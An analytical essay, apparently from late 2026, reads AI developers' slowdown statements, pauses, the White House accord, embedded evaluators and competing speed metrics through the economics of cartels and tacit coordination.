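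Shops do something similar when they promise to match any lower price. Economists suspect that such promises can keep prices high, because a shop gains few customers by undercutting a rival that will match it. In the same way, a developer might hesitate to cut corners if it expected the others to follow and cancel its advantage. But the clauses look more like ways out of the companies' own commitments than threats, because the three companies wrote only that they might respond, and a rival that considers the danger small wouldn't mind if they did.

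In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, it would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is roughly how the leader behaves in models of AI races, where a clear lead lets a developer take precautions without falling behind.

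### From a staff petition to four industry leaders

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that quickly gathered more than 1,100 signatures. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

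Support was uneven across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), by a GitHub user who copied the list that day, reports 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That left about 18 of the 1,134 for all other employers, including SpaceXAI.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. The standard theory of collusion explains little about how rivals reach that point. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so it was not entirely the work of staff.

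OpenAI paused some training in July because of a security incident, Axios reports. On 18 August, it announced another pause and moved resources into safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). This pause stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers.

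Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, a Saturday. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.
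3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

He did not propose halting training, and he warned that "progress will still seem fast". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought the most achievable international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would be a speed limit on self-improving AI.

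Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and his rivals replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", which surprised people because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". None of them named a model to delay or gave a date.

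Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News. Within days, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so private contact had begun before the public exchange. By the end of that week, subscribers had sued over the alleged agreement in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

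According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because of another security incident. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

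### The White House accord

President Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, but on 29 September he and senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee.

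None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei called it "a start".

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, talk between sellers mattered most in groups of about this size. The students in that experiment could talk about anything, but these companies would take a large legal risk if they used a safety meeting to discuss prices or release dates.

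### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also described steps Anthropic had taken alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

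Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal in the same news cycle. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

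### Business during the slowdown

The companies went on launching products and raising money throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Steps to slow down | Releases and money |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | – | OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay and his rivals' replies | – |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then a personal assistant |
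| 28–29 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign the accord | Reports that OpenAI seeks at least $30 billion; details of Anthropic's share listing leak |
| November | – | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google Hydrogen and Neon |
| 19 November | – | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals its delay and adopts the 14-day wait | – |

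*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the November releases, and Basu reports the fundraising. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers waited that long for a better top model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. The companies could use much of this computing power to serve customers instead of training models, but a long slowdown in revenue would be very hard to bear with obligations that large. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when a member could not cover its interest payments.

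Release dates are a poor guide to the pace of development because developers use their strongest models internally first. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. In October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

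No Chinese developer is known to have announced a comparable delay. Berkowitz said in September that nobody in China had changed their mind in the same way. Amodei accepts that this limits how much American companies can slow down, arguing that Chinese developers would overtake them if they slowed by more than their lead. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, and he welcomes their steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

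### Four readings of the same events

There is mixed evidence of tacit coordination, in which each developer holds back because it expects the others to do so only as long as it does. The quick replies, the earlier private contacts and Altman's remarks to staff before the essay appeared suggest coordination, but the delays themselves do not. OpenAI paused in July and August, before any rival had promised anything, and resumed on 1 October although no rival had announced that it was speeding up. Anthropic did not disclose its six-week delay until 30 November, so unless it had told rivals privately, the delay gave them no reason to hold back in return before then. Neither Google nor SpaceXAI is known to have delayed a model.

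OpenAI's conduct looks more like a series of separate reactions to its own incidents. It stopped when something went wrong and resumed when it had better safeguards. Anthropic's delay fits this pattern less well, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But he had urged every developer to act as if OpenAI's July incident had been its own, so that incident could still have influenced both companies without either having any expectation about what the other would do.

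A third possibility is that developers talked about slowing down but hardly did. The main evidence for this is METR's estimate and the November releases, though the estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic held itself to twice the previous year's pace when it would otherwise have reached 2.2 times, that would be a cut of about 9%, but an outsider comparing the two years would see only an acceleration. METR's data also ended in late October, and a delay in pretraining may not show up in a model's abilities for months.

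Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or 5–7% of the postponement, because research continues in the meantime and the later training run can use better methods. He thinks his model slightly understates this delay. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The second delay is longer than 14 days because the wait would apply to successive models.

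Commercial self-interest could explain some of the timing. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in early September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees chips to serve customers, so a pause costs less than usual during a shortage. A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices drew them to Anthropic, so that those companies will copy the practices. Berkowitz writes that public restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

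But self-interest does not explain everything. OpenAI gave up at least some sales when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and put off its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules in most areas, and thinks that companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably want federal law to override state rules and limit its liability.

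The readings can overlap, and a developer may have several motives for one delay. They do predict different things.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | A developer shortens its delay soon after learning that a rival has sped up | Delays that stay the same whatever rivals do |
| Separate reactions | Internal records that tie each pause to a failed test or an incident | Records that discuss rivals' plans as a condition |
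| Talk without restraint | Training plans that show the same dates before and after the announcements | Finished models or approved training runs left idle |
| Commercial self-interest | Pauses that begin when chips are short and end when supply improves | Pauses that continue when they cost large sales |

The companies hold most of this evidence. Embedded evaluators could see some of it, and so could the *Buist* plaintiffs if a judge let them demand documents. Separate reactions are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses based on the public evidence so far, which shows developers coordinating their language and some of their data more clearly than their pace.

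### Evaluators as monitors

A developer can break a promise about its pace of development long before it releases anything, so someone has to check from inside the company. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators who would do this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Both companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, on different terms. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz calls the four groups "somewhat embedded".

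METR's review of Anthropic indicates how quickly this kind of monitoring can work. METR published it on 5 November, about 12 weeks after the start of the period it examined. If Anthropic had sharply increased its pace in mid-August, its rivals could have read about it within three months. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, restraint survives if rivals notice within six months. METR's finding was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown and whose shares were about to go on sale. This is some evidence that evaluators will publish unwelcome results.

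METR doesn't charge for its work, but it relies on the companies for access and computing credits, and a company that disliked its reports could end the voluntary arrangement. The accord calls for outside auditors at all six companies, but they would check safety controls rather than the pace of development. A developer that slowed down would also want to know about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but no report on them comparable to METR's report on Anthropic is publicly known.

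Evaluators can check some promises much more easily than others. Anthropic's 14-day wait concerns a date and a use, so someone with access to its internal records could confirm it, much as the light-bulb cartel's laboratory tested bulbs. Evaluators can't check "pacing the frontier" this way until developers agree on what to measure.

### Two companies, two yardsticks

The developers began publishing measures of their own speed in September, when Anthropic described several (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In early December, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a single common measure and published its own scores over time.

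Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

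Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because companies can game those tests and argue about what the results mean. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was interested but doubtful, objecting that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of abilities, that companies could game it too, and that it might push them to focus on post-training. Anthropic would rather compare several measures, though it later shared information about its own perplexity scores.

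Kaplan's last objection raises a problem like the one in the light-bulb cartel, where some makers got round the limit by using higher-voltage bulbs. A developer subject to a perplexity limit could likewise improve its models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

The scores are also hard to compare across companies. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. If another company's model gave it the same probability but divided it into two tokens instead of three, its perplexity would be 8, even though the two models would be equally good at predicting the passage. To compare scores, companies have to use the same text and correct for how their models divide it.

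Other measures differ by far more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the longest task, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. If developers agreed to stop at 40-hour tasks, models could reach that limit on the extrapolated estimate when OpenAI's figure was little more than an hour.

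AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) both report that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about when to slow down as well as what to measure. Pachocki wants a ceiling on how capable models may become, while Amodei's waiting period would limit the speed of development without setting a final level. Under a shared ceiling, the leader has to stop first and the others can catch up, whereas a shared speed limit tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Parekh's comparison gives the two companies' best models identical scores, so at present neither has an obvious reason to favour one rule as a way to gain on the other. Both would lose ground to Google and SpaceXAI under a ceiling.

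OpenAI had not settled the question internally either. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. Stigler predicted this sort of difficulty when he listed directions of research among the hardest things for rivals to agree on.

### What happens to a developer that speeds up?

None of the 2026 statements includes a penalty for developers that fail to slow down. Members of a price cartel can threaten a price war, and the light-bulb makers fined one another. AI developers could threaten to return to full speed, but none has done so, and the threat would not be very believable from developers that have just described full-speed development as a danger to the world.

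The temptation to ignore an agreed wait could grow quickly. Suppose frontier models arrive every 13 weeks and one developer ignores a 14-day wait that the others observe. If the wait stopped research completely, that developer would gain two weeks per model, or eight weeks a year. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so an eight-week gain could be enough to change their ranking. The real gain would be smaller, because developers can keep using older models for research during the wait.

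Even without the threat of retaliation by rivals, a developer might be deterred from abandoning pacing because staff who signed the July statement could leave, and customers or officials might object. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. This would create a legal threat in place of the threat of retaliation that developers have not made. For now, the promises are mostly unilateral and unconditional, and a rival can benefit from another developer's caution without being cautious itself.

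### Too weak, or too close to a cartel

Lifland welcomes the evaluators and the waiting period but thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. He doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to control AI much more capable than people, and expects it to take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause in AI research and then an attempt to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He also prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research, which inspectors can count, to rules that block a model once it reaches a certain level of ability.

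*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, suggests that it may be best to begin with domestic rules. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level is developed within a jurisdiction, which makes pacing something a government does.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's unilateral steps. Amodei hopes to lead a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so he thinks the strategy improves safety too little to justify a faster race.

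According to Berkowitz, the investor David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on the night of the first essay to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has partly met that challenge, since it delayed a model and adopted the wait before any law required it. But Sacks didn't specify a minimum slowdown, and a delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days would probably not satisfy him. Two weeks after his challenge, he praised the companies that signed the accord for accepting responsibility for safety, although the accord doesn't require them to slow down.

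If Lifland's estimate is right, the delays so far are too short to have harmed customers much. Critics who fear a cartel, such as the FTC's chairman, worry more about what would follow if the developers obtained an antitrust exemption. Lifland thinks a joint slowdown of several years would do far more for safety, but if the developers ran it themselves, it would also give them far more time without serious competition.
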